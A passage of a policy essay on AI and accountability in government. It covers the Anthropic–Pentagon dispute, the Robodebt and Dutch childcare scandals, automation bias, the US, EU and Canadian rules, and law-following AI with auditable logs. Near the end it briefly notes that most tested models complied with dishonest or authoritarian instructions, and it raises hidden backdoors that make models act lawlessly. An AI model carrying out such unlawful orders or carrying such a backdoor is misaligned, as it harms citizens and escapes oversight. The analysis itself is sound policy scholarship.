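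Competition among AI companies protects a government from its suppliers, but it also makes them a weak check on the government. Anthropic could not stop the government from using AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon could go to Anthropic's rivals. If five companies could do the work and each independently had a 50% chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 3% of the time.

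OpenAI, another supplier, says its Pentagon contracts also allow no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. It said so in principles published in July, which Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes. If that is accurate, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI roughly the same limits it punished another company for insisting on, though the exact wording may differ in ways that matter. In a February memo to his staff, Amodei, who runs a competing company, dismissed the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed to as "safety theater".

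Resisting the government was also expensive. Anthropic told the court that the full ban would cost it 50% to 100% of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. It could afford to refuse because it had many other customers. In November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A small contractor that made 90% of its sales to the Pentagon could hardly have afforded to refuse.

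The courts limited what the government could do, and the government complied with Lin's temporary order for more than five months. Neither court decided whether the two uses were acceptable. That depends on laws that Congress could change, and companies can only influence Congress.

Even where Anthropic's limits applied, the company had only the Pentagon's promise to follow them. It had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. If officials had secretly used Claude to monitor Americans, Anthropic would probably have found out only if one of them told someone.

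## Accountability for automated decisions

Even if someone reveals that a government has misused AI or made a serious mistake with it, somebody still has to correct the problem. The argument's fifth premise is that courts, legislatures and other outside bodies will not make up for the loss of internal checks. Whether this is true depends on how well these bodies can hold a government to account for decisions that software made or shaped.

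Accountability for a decision requires four things. An identifiable person or office must be *responsible* for it. Somebody must be able to give the *reasons* for it. The person it affects must be able to *contest* it. A body with enough power must be able to impose a *remedy*, such as cancelling the decision or ordering compensation.

Suppose software cuts a disabled man's home care from eight hours a day to five, and he wants to know who decided this. The minister may blame the department, the department its contractor, and the contractor the data the department supplied. Each may be partly right, and perhaps no official has read his file.

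People affected by an automated decision also want to know the reason for it. If a program follows fixed rules, the agency can release the calculation behind each result. A model that learned from past cases may produce a score that no official can explain. A language model will give a fluent explanation, but it may not match how the model reached its answer. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh note that Arkansas and Idaho replaced nurses with algorithms to decide how much home care people needed. Some patients lost 20% to 50% of their care, and in Arkansas even the algorithm's creators could not fully explain how it worked.

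If he appeals, he has to show what the software got wrong without knowing what it did. In practice he has to prove that he needs eight hours, when the state should have to justify the cut. He may win back his three hours. But if the software made the same mistake with 10,000 people and only 100 of them appeal, the other 9,900 wrong decisions will stand unless somebody corrects the rule.

The records that software keeps can help hold officials to account, but only if outsiders can see them. In Australia and the Netherlands, outsiders eventually saw them because official inquiries could summon witnesses and demand documents.

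### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme matched two databases and divided one number by another, without using modern AI. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, investigated the scheme. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview.

The Department of Human Services had long compared the income that welfare recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the worst mismatches a year. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. In 2015 the government decided to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three earlier financial years, with as little work by officers as possible.

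The new system prompted the recipient to explain the mismatch online. If she didn't reply, or only confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that income evenly over the fortnights of the period and calculated her entitlement from that average.

A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claim benefits for the other half, when she has no income. She declares this correctly and owes nothing, but averaging gives her an income of A$500 in every fortnight. If the rules let her earn A$300 a fortnight and then cut her benefit by 50 cents for each extra dollar (invented figures), the system calculates that she was overpaid A$100 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. It bills her for A$1,300 plus a 10% penalty, a total of A$1,430.

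The law based benefits on what people earned each fortnight, so that they got help when they needed it. Averaging income could be accurate only for people with steady pay. Peter Whiteford, who advised the commission, notes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it worked especially badly for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

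Recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Staff left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people had made contact, so the department could expect to bill many who had never seen its letter.

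By late January 2017, four months after the full launch, the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

### How Robodebt survived its critics

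Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year left out the word "averaging" and falsely claimed that the way the department assessed income would not change. By Christmas 2016, newspapers had published many reports of wrong debts, and they also reported a young man's suicide. Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics in the media. The ombudsman, whose job was to investigate complaints about the government, asked about the scheme's legality but accepted the departments' explanations. Ministers then routinely cited his April 2017 report when others questioned the scheme.

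Some recipients appealed to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those people's debts without appealing the rulings, and kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients rarely heard of them. In August 2018 an outside law firm also concluded in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody asked the firm to finish the opinion.

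Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, both represented by legal-aid lawyers, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case. But government lawyers sought advice from the solicitor-general, who said in September that averaging could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government stopped relying on averaging alone on 19 November 2019, almost three years after the press had exposed the problem. It settled Amato's case with a court declaration that her debt had no valid basis.

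In principle, one successful challenge to a centrally automated rule should fix it for everyone. Robodebt shows how an agency can prevent that by conceding to each person who brings a challenge. The average refund was just under A$2,000, so conceding 1,000 cases would have cost the government about A$2 million and left it with more than A$740 million that it had no right to keep.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends a clear path to review, plain explanations of how automated decisions work, and publication of the algorithms. It also suggests that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions on social security, which would make it harder to buy off critics one at a time. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose criticism helped prompt the law firm's opinion,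 argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state gives parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents pay the rest of the cost. For years, the tax office held that parents who had not paid their full share were entitled to no allowance at all. If a family received €12,000 but paid only €900 of its own €1,000 share, the office could demand the whole €12,000 back. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019.

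The office used software earlier in the process, to choose whom to investigate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that from 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, and gave higher scores to parents without Dutch nationality. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, without being shown why the model had selected each one.

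In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials accused thousands of families of fraud under a law that parliament had passed. The officials decided whom to accuse, and they picked some targets without the algorithm that is commonly blamed for the scandal. In 2014, for example, they stopped the allowances of more than 200 families who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven.

Parents had to prove that they were entitled to the childcare allowance, often without knowing what they had done wrong. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reports the first parliamentary inquiry's findings, including that parents lost the allowance without being told why and that dual nationality counted as suspicious. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple who had to repay €1,500 a month,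 more than the mother earned. When they fell behind, their penalties grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care.

Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused between 2004 and 2019. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh give a figure of 35,000 families. The true number is disputed because the government compensated people generously. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites a report by the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 parents who received €30,000 or more were not victims. Counts of children taken from affected families range from about 1,600 to 3,104, but they do not show how many would have stayed at home without the scandal.

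Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote in 2017 that the office had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act. The national ombudsman also criticised the office that year. The lawyer Eva González Pérez, two members of parliament and several journalists had to force the facts out. The court changed its position in October 2019, and the government resigned in January 2021.

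A second inquiry, by the Dutch House of Representatives, blamed all three branches of government in its report *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024). Parliament passed bad laws and did not fix them, the executive acted unlawfully, and judges ignored results they knew were devastating. Agencies also had a financial reason to look for fraud where none existed, because they counted the money they clawed back as a return on their investigations. The committee warned that this "could happen again tomorrow".

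### Concentrated power or error at scale?

Both scandals were serious failures of accountability, but they don't prove that automation concentrated power, because a government can make terrible mistakes with everyone's cooperation.

| | Robodebt | Dutch scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Did software replace people who could have stopped a wrong decision? | Yes, it replaced most of the officers' checks | Partly, but officials still decided the cases a model picked |
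| Did leaders avoid asking for consent they needed? | Yes, Parliament never voted for averaging | No, parliament passed the law |
| Did many people go along? | Yes, including lawyers and senior officials | Yes, including judges |
| Did leaders aim it at political opponents? | No sign of it | No sign of it, though officials singled out people by nationality |

Robodebt is the better example of concentration. At 20,000 reviews a year, officers would have needed 43 years to get through 866,857 cases, and any officer could have looked at a file and found no debt. The scheme was only possible because ministers no longer needed those officers' judgement. Ministers also avoided a vote in Parliament. Making averaging lawful would have meant changing people's entitlements retrospectively, which the commission was sure would have met opposition there. The department instead changed what people owed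 by putting the rule into software.

Robodebt still depended on many people. Senior officials misled the ombudsman, lawyers wrote convenient advice, and the department had to bring in many temporary staff when the online system failed. The scheme did not deliver the savings ministers wanted.

In the Dutch scandal, power was spread widely. Hundreds of politicians, officials and judges could have objected, but most went along with the policy for years. The scandal is therefore stronger evidence against the argument's first premise, that officials restrain their leaders, than for its second, that AI removes this restraint. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (2023) likewise examines the scandal as a failure of parliamentary and judicial control.

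Voters did little to correct these failures either. Australia's government lost the May 2022 election, and its successor set up the royal commission, but Robodebt had ended two and a half years earlier. In the Netherlands, Mark Rutte's government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, but his party won the election two months later and he remained prime minister until 2024.

### Putting a person in the loop

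The usual remedy for bad automated decisions is human review, but automation bias can lead reviewers to approve the software's mistakes. Suppose software gets 5,000 of 100,000 cases wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 1,000 people still get a wrong decision. If they catch only 10%, 4,500 people do, and the agency can claim that an official approved each of those decisions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of automation bias from aviation and other monitoring work. People overlook problems that the system did not flag, and they follow its advice when it is wrong. The strength of the bias varies with the task, the design of the screen and whether the reviewer is accountable for the result.

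Public officials may be less gullible than this suggests. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction that other evidence gave them reason to doubt, and it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert.

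In one of the earlier experiments, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype. The civil servants were not, perhaps because the researchers tested them soon after the childcare scandal. But a caseworker who trusts software only as much as she trusts an experienced colleague may still approve most of its mistakes.

Officials sometimes go back to ignoring automated tools. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson in which judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits. This protects defendants from the tool's errors but also deprives them of any improvement it might have brought.

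Training or selection may affect how readily people follow an AI system when it is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public on a task where an AI system helped them identify something. On easy items where the AI was wrong, the cadets' odds of following it were about 60% lower. People's general beliefs about AI made no clear difference. The result may not apply to civilian officials such as benefits clerks, and the experiment does not show whether the gap comes from military training or from the type of person who applies to West Point.

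A language model's output is harder to review than a risk score because it is a finished draft with its own arguments. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible. It also cites research from 2010 showing that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot on their minds, as they would in an office with a backlog. Researchers do not seem to have tested civil servants on language model drafts as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested them on predictions.

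The evidence so far on language models in public offices comes mostly from interviews. *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of the British public sector, describes a near miss in which a social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, and the summary "called out something completely different". She noticed because she read the summary, and a colleague said that otherwise the person assessed might not have got the right care plan.

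She was well placed to catch the mistake because she had an assessment to compare with the summary and was dealing with one person's case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists conditions that make such checks more likely. Reviewers need to know that they may overrule the system, to have practised on cases where it is wrong, and to see how confident it is and what its answer was based on. They also need to be able to overrule it without harming their careers, which is difficult if managers judge them by how many cases they close.

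An outside body can test whether officials are approving the software's advice without reviewing it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests random audits and a record of how often each official rejects the advice. An official who approves 500 cases in an eight-hour day spends less than a minute on each and can't be reading the files. For the most serious decisions, the paper also proposes requiring officials to write their own reasons, which is harder to do without thinking than clicking "approve".

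Review can also fail when the rule itself is wrong, however good the reviewers are, because they usually check cases against the rule. A diligent reviewer at Robodebt could have confirmed that the system had correctly divided the student's income by 26 and still approved a debt that had no basis in law. To stop the debt, the reviewer would have needed the authority to question the rule and superiors who wanted to hear about the problem.

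### Too fast to stop, too hidden to trace

Courts and legislatures mostly act after the event, and automation lets a government do more harm before they respond. Robodebt went from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week. A judge can order an agency to stop, but only after someone has found out what is happening, hired a lawyer and filed a case. If that takes ten working days, an agency that makes 50,000 decisions a day will have made another 500,000.

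Military systems could act much faster. Rozenshtein imagines a foreign AI probing the US electricity grid at 3:47 a.m. An American system detects the probe in 30 milliseconds, picks a counterattack within a second and disrupts the other country's military networks within three minutes. An officer learns of this at 3:51, the president at breakfast, and congressional leaders later that day from CNN.

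The scenario is fictional, and it leaves out an earlier opportunity for oversight. Officials would have had to authorize the system to counterattack long before that night. Congress could review such authorizations at an ordinary human pace if it knew they existed.

A victim may also be unable to tell who acted. According to the Lawfare article, people can usually verify whether a person is a federal officer, but an AI agent can act online without revealing whom it works for. If an AI agent broke into an opposition politician's email, she might suspect the government but have no agency to name in a lawsuit. Unless she could identify who was responsible, she could hardly begin to use the other three parts of accountability.

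Secrecy makes accountability for automated decisions even harder in national security. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes AI systems that even their users cannot fully explain, inside agencies that keep their work classified. An outsider reviewing such a system would need both permission to examine it and a way to understand how it works.

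*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of the book, explains how this affects the people who are supposed to check such programmes. Government lawyers have to judge whether an operation is legal, but may be unable to trace the data behind it, particularly if a contractor trained the model. Members of Congress may not know that AI helped write an intelligence report or caused a weapon to fail, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. They may also not be very keen to find out, because both parties regard AI as essential to competition with China.

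Existing rules for secret operations also fit AI badly. The executive has to tell Congress about certain covert actions, each of which has a beginning and an end. Patel notes that an AI system supporting military command may run continuously, so Congress would have to decide which of its many outputs must be reported.

Governments can reveal more than they are willing to admit. Congress has required officials to consider declassifying important opinions of the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. As a result, the public has learned how some programmes worked and whether agencies obeyed the court. Deeks also describes two cases in which public opposition led security agencies to change their plans for AI.

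Opaque software is probably a smaller obstacle to accountability in ordinary government than in national security. Anyone who knew about Robodebt's income averaging could have checked its arithmetic by hand, yet the scheme lasted for years because the department hid legal advice and ignored rulings. Making AI easier to explain would not have solved that problem.

### Appeals written by AI

Citizens can use AI too, and it may help them with the parts of accountability that are hardest for an individual. A chatbot can explain an official letter, find the relevant rule and draft an appeal at almost no cost. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), applicants for US food benefits said they wanted help from language models with tasks such as explaining how the rules applied to their own situation. They also complained that caseworkers interpreted the same policy in different ways.

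A chatbot could have shown many Robodebt victims that the department had simply divided their annual income by 26, but it could not have produced a missing payslip from an employer that had closed.

In *Flood warning*, published in Computer Weekly, Tom Loosemore, a British consultant on digital services, describes asking an AI agent whether his local property tax was fair. It replied that his house was in a higher tax band than all his neighbours' and proposed next steps. He stopped there, but thought the agent could have gathered the evidence, written the appeal and submitted it for about 12 pence. He argues that many public services stay affordable only because confusing procedures deter people from using them, and that agents will remove this barrier.

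Loosemore also reports that UK benefit appeals have risen by more than 60% since the first AI tools for benefits appeared in 2022. The figure comes from a dashboard by Chris Schmitz, a doctoral student in Berlin, which tracks rises in demand that "might be attributed" to AI.

The Ministry of Justice's tribunal statistics make the rise look less remarkable. The tribunal received about half a million social security appeals in 2012–13. Appeals fell steeply after the government made claimants ask for an internal reconsideration first, but still exceeded 200,000 in 2017–18. They fell again in the pandemic, when the government suspended many benefit reviews, so a rise measured from 2022 starts from a low point.

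New claims for disability benefits also rose sharply after the pandemic. If the department makes 60% more decisions and the same share of people appeal, appeals rise by 60% even if nobody uses AI. To show that AI was responsible, researchers would need to know the number of appeals per decision and which appeals were written with AI. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so AI can hardly explain growth before then. It may well have contributed since, but the 60% figure does not show how much.

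More appeals strengthen accountability only if somebody hears them. Suppose a tribunal can decide 10,000 cases a month and receives 9,000. If appeals rise by 60% to 14,400, its backlog grows by 4,400 a month, or more than 50,000 a year. A government could hire more judges, let software decide appeals too, or tighten the rules so that fewer people have grounds to complain. Loosemore expects some tightening and regrets that it will remove grey areas, which sometimes let officials be generous.

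### Why people feel they lose control

Public pressure helped to end both scandals, so it matters how people react when a government starts to use AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) tested these reactions with about 1,200 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read three short descriptions of official work, one each on taxes, welfare claims and bail. Some versions described people doing the work. Others described AI doing it and listed the benefits, and some of these added a paragraph about the risk that the state would come to depend on AI, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

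The participants then rated their trust in the government and their sense that control was slipping away, both on scales from 1 to 7:

| Version | Average sense of lost control |
|---|---|
| People do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits only | about 4.5 |
| AI does it, with benefits and a risk | 5.36 to 5.43 |

When the description mentioned only AI's benefits, trust rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but people felt less in control. When it included any of the three risks, trust fell below the level for human officials. Answers fell on the "losing control" side of the scale for 45% of people when human officials did the work and for 82% when the description said the state would depend on AI. Between 66% and 71% of people, depending on the risk they read about, wanted the state to use less AI.

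The large effects are not very surprising, because the researchers had just told participants that the state would become dependent or that participants could not challenge a decision. Reading a paragraph also differs from dealing with a real agency for years. The result for the purely favourable description is more interesting, because the researchers had not suggested any danger to those readers.

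Wuttke and his colleagues warn of "failure by success". A government automates routine work, the service improves and people trust it more, so the government automates further. By the time the public notices the loss of control, the state no longer has the staff to undo the automation. On that view, the danger is greatest when a system works well, because a bad scheme like Robodebt gives hundreds of thousands of people a reason to complain.

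## Rules and designs to keep government AI in check

Automation may be hard to undo, so safeguards need to be in place early and stay in force even when a leader wants to remove them. Most current rules on government AI aim to prevent errors and discrimination. These rules help with accountability, but in some countries the executive can change them without the legislature's approval.

### A memo that a president can replace

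The main US rules are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo of 3 April 2025 that binds executive departments and agencies, including independent regulators. An agency that uses high-impact AI must test it first, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train its operators. It must also provide human oversight and, where appropriate, let people appeal to a human reviewer. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Agencies had a year to comply, after which they had to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet the requirements.

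Some uses, such as identifying criminal suspects, assessing asylum seekers and detecting benefit fraud, count as high-impact unless the agency explains in writing why they are not. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. But the officer also has to promote AI throughout the agency, which gives them a reason to grant waivers generously. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

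The memo does not cover AI in national security systems. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the rules on high-impact AI, and the Pentagon has to follow those rules only for its ordinary systems. National security AI has its own policies, and DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that in June President Trump pressed national security agencies to speed up.

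OMB, which is part of the president's own office, enforces the memo. The memo gives the public no rights, so someone harmed by an untested system would have to sue under another law. The memo replaced a year-old one from the Biden administration. Trump had already revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Congress passed laws in 2020 and 2022 that require guidance from OMB and inventories from agencies, but it left most of the content to OMB.

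An administration can also narrow a rule by interpreting it. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes screening people for federal jobs. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) said that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Both positions can be right if a person makes the decision mainly on other grounds, but the software still helps choose officials who might one day refuse an order.

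In December 2025, OMB issued another memo, which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful about facts and politically neutral. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reports that agencies should be able to end a supplier's contract if it refuses to fix a breach, and that some suppliers may have to disclose their system prompts and filters. The memo exempts national security systems and, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, expires after two years.

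The December memo shows that a government can specify in a contract how a model must behave. Congress could use the same method to require models that refuse unlawful orders. An administration could also misuse it, because the officials who decide whether a model is neutral could punish a supplier whose model contradicts them.

### A binding law in Europe and a directive in Canada

The EU's AI Act binds public bodies in every member state as well as companies. Before a benefits office first uses a high-risk system, it has to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* and send the results to a regulator. The assessment describes how and how often the office will use the system, which groups the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The office also has to tell people when it uses such a system in decisions about them, and keep the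 system's logs for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, policing and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. As passed in 2024, the act also gave public bodies until August 2030 to make older systems comply. A ministry that automates quickly could therefore finish automating before it has to carry out any assessments.

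The EU's AI Act exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. National regulators enforce the act, but each member state decides whether regulators can fine its public bodies. No single leader can repeal the act, because repeal requires the approval of the European Parliament and most member states' governments. A national leader could still underfund the regulator or call a system a matter of national security. The European Commission could then sue the country, but such cases usually take years.

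Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to answer a questionnaire about a planned system. The answers place the system on one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. Departments must also publish the assessment, explain decisions to the people they affect and tell them how to challenge the result.

| | United States | European Union | Canada |
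|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Federal executive agencies | Public bodies and companies | Most federal departments |
| What is exempt? | National security systems, and intelligence agencies from the high-impact rules | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | National security systems, in the directive's first version |
| Who enforces it? | OMB and each agency's AI officer | National regulators, with the EU's court above them | The Treasury Board and its staff |
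| Who can repeal it? | The president, through OMB | The European Parliament and member states together | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Canada's directive is as easy to repeal as the American memo, but it applies to any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including software that follows fixed rules. OMB's definition of AI leaves out systems "defined only by human-defined rules", and the EU's definition has a similar limit, so neither would have covered Robodebt's simple arithmetic.

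These rules make officials test software and record its risks, but none of them was designed to stop a leader from misusing a system that works perfectly. Software that accurately identified political opponents could pass an accuracy test. The rules also exempt armies and intelligence services, where an unlawful order would do the most damage.

### Software that refuses unlawful orders

Law-following AI would refuse instructions to break the law, even from its user or owner. Cullen O'Keefe, one of the three legal scholars who wrote in Lawfare, set out the idea with colleagues in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which does whatever its owner wants.

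The transfer of tax records to ICE illustrates how a law-following agent could work. The tax agency's software accepted requests without a real address. A law-following agent would compare each request with the statute's conditions and return any that listed "unknown address", giving the reason. If an official told it to proceed anyway, it would refuse, record the instruction and refer the matter to someone with authority to settle it.

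To build in this restraint, developers could train the model to refuse, have a second model check each action before the first one takes it, or set up the database to release no record without a valid court order or case number. The database restraint is the most reliable because it does not depend on a model's judgement, but it works only for rules that a computer can check exactly, such as requiring a valid case number, and not for standards such as "reasonable suspicion".

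A rule that government AI must refuse to help break the law would be more practical if it were limited to breaches involving constitutional rights, serious crimes, elections, court orders and the use of force. Agencies sometimes miss statutory deadlines, and a model that stopped work in response would make the delay worse. Forethought suggests, as a minimum, that government AI should not help anyone undermine the constitutional order, although it admits that this would be hard to assess.

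Law-following AI protects people from a leader who breaks the law, but not from one who can change it. In Hungary, a system that followed the 2025 law on banned marches might have identified people at Pride, while one that put EU law first might have refused. Even a perfect law-following system would also have done little for Dutch parents in the childcare scandal. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule on allowances for years, so the software would have had to demand the money back, whereas human officials could at least have used their discretion.

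The model would also make mistakes. Suppose officials give it 1 million instructions a year, of which 1,000 are unlawful. If it refuses 90% of the unlawful instructions and 1% of the lawful ones, it will refuse 900 unlawful instructions and 9,990 lawful ones. Officials would soon assume that any refusal was a mistake. If it refused only 0.01% of lawful instructions, it would wrongly refuse about 100, and nine out of ten refusals would be right. The list of offences therefore needs to be short and clear, and doubtful cases should go to a person.

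Officials could also give the model false information, such as a claim that a judge had approved a search. To check this, the model would need access to the court's own records. Present models are also a weak starting point, since most complied with dishonest or authoritarian instructions in the tests described earlier.

### When the government's lawyers approve the order

When a government gives an unlawful order, one of its lawyers has often already written an opinion explaining why it is legal. In the United States, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel writes opinions that the rest of the executive treats as binding. In 2002 it approved interrogation methods that included waterboarding, in which interrogators make a prisoner feel that he is drowning. In 2010, under President Obama, it approved the killing of an American citizen, Anwar al-Awlaki, who the government said was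 planning attacks from Yemen. That opinion stayed secret until a court ordered its release in 2014.

If a model follows these opinions, a president can remove its restraint by having a loyal lawyer write a memo. If it doesn't, a company's model is overriding the government's official view of the law. A February 2025 executive order sharpens this conflict by declaring the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on all executive employees. The order applies to people, but an administration would presumably expect the same of software.

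Government lawyers can also act as an internal check. Jack Goldsmith, the law professor who questioned Rozenshtein about presidential control, ran the Office of Legal Counsel in 2003 and 2004. He withdrew one of its opinions on torture and concluded that part of a secret surveillance programme was unlawful. Senior Justice Department officials prepared to resign over the programme, and President George W. Bush agreed to change it. A model that followed the office's earlier opinion would have kept the programme running throughout. It would also have followed Goldsmith's new advice at once, which could be an advantage, but only while someone like him held the job.

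One compromise would be to rank the sources. The model would obey a court order addressed to its agency before any executive opinion. On ordinary matters, it would accept an executive opinion only if the relevant committees in Congress had received it, so a secret memo would not be enough. For irreversible actions, such as a killing, it would also need approval from outside the executive. The Lawfare article asks whether the effects of the office's opinions need reform and whether government AI could comply with court orders automatically, but it does not propose answers.

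Courts are slow and sometimes disagree, as the two rulings on Anthropic did. A ranking would determine whose opinion the model follows, but somebody would still have to decide what to do in the days or months before a judge rules. Under the EU's rule on live facial recognition, for example, police may start first in an emergency and ask for approval within 24 hours. This works because police can stop a search if approval is refused, but it would not work for a missile strike.

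### Does the model then hold the power?

A model that can refuse the president's orders has a kind of veto, even though nobody elected the model or the company that trained it. The Pentagon raised a version of this concern about Claude. Every copy of the model may refuse at the same time, so it can stop work that one reluctant official could only delay.

The usual reply is that refusing is different from taking charge. If a model declines to cancel pensions, they stay as they were, and officials can still go to court or cancel them by hand. This reply works well for new and harmful actions but poorly for services that people rely on. If a model wrongly judged disaster payments to be illegal and refused to process them, the refusal would do great harm.

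The objection is much weaker if elected representatives write the list of things a model must refuse, publish it and keep it short. The company would then be applying a public rule, as a bank does when it freezes an account under a sanctions law. Outsiders would have to test the model before use, partly because a developer could hide its own preferences among the required refusals. The Lawfare article also raises the question of how anyone could be sure that a model has no hidden "backdoors" that make it act lawlessly in certain conditions.

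Someone also has to be able to overrule a mistaken refusal, or the model's errors would be final. The president shouldn't be able to do it alone, because then the model's refusals wouldn't restrain him. A judge on call could decide urgent cases, as judges already do with search warrants. This would slow the government down only when the model refused.

An army also has reason to hesitate because an enemy who knew what a weapon would refuse to do could trigger a refusal, for example by making a military convoy look like an ambulance convoy. The Lawfare scholars raise this problem for any legal limit that commanders cannot easily override. It is a good reason to apply the strictest limits to military AI used at home, where a coup would take place and foreign enemies are a smaller concern.

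A leader could get around law-following AI by changing the model's instructions, having it retrained or buying a different one. A contract clause would do little to stop him, since his own officials write the contract. A statute that barred spending on untested models would be harder to evade. Forethought notes that Congress passes bills for the military and the intelligence agencies every year, so supporters would have regular opportunities to add such a rule. A president could still defy it, but he would need engineers to alter the model and technicians to install it, and any of them could refuse or tell someone. Law-following AI would replace a check by thousands of clerks with a check by a few dozen specialists. That is better than no check, but it would be far weaker if the president could choose the specialists.

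### Logs that outsiders can check

Forethought proposes that the law require comprehensive logs of government AI use and treat them as federal records, which officials may not destroy as they please. A log could record each instruction, who gave it, what data the model used and what actions it took. Logs would mainly remedy weak accountability, because they would make an unlawful order harder to deny but would not stop it. They would also partly replace the insiders who used to disclose abuses, and could reveal who searched for a critic's name in a surveillance database.

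Current American practice is looser. In August 2026 the National Archives issued *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), which covers inputs, outputs and audit trails. Will (2026) reports in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that using AI does not by itself create a federal record. Agencies should keep material they rely on to make decisions, prompts they use for official purposes and anything they circulate to others. They need not keep query results they do not use or material produced for "personal convenience". Each agency decides which of its material falls into each category.

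This makes sense for an official who asks a chatbot to shorten an email, but it could miss the most important evidence. If three models refuse a minister's unlawful order and a fourth complies, the minister could argue that the three refusals were unused results. The companies may have no copy either, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data, according to Forethought. A better rule would require a record of every instruction that a model refused, even if nobody used the reply.

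An agency can make later tampering with its logs easy to detect. Software adds a short code to each log entry, calculated from that entry and the previous code, so changing one entry changes every later code. If the agency sends the latest code to a court each evening, the court can check the log years later without having seen any secrets until then. The method cannot reveal an instruction that was never logged, so logging has to be part of the system that carries out the work.

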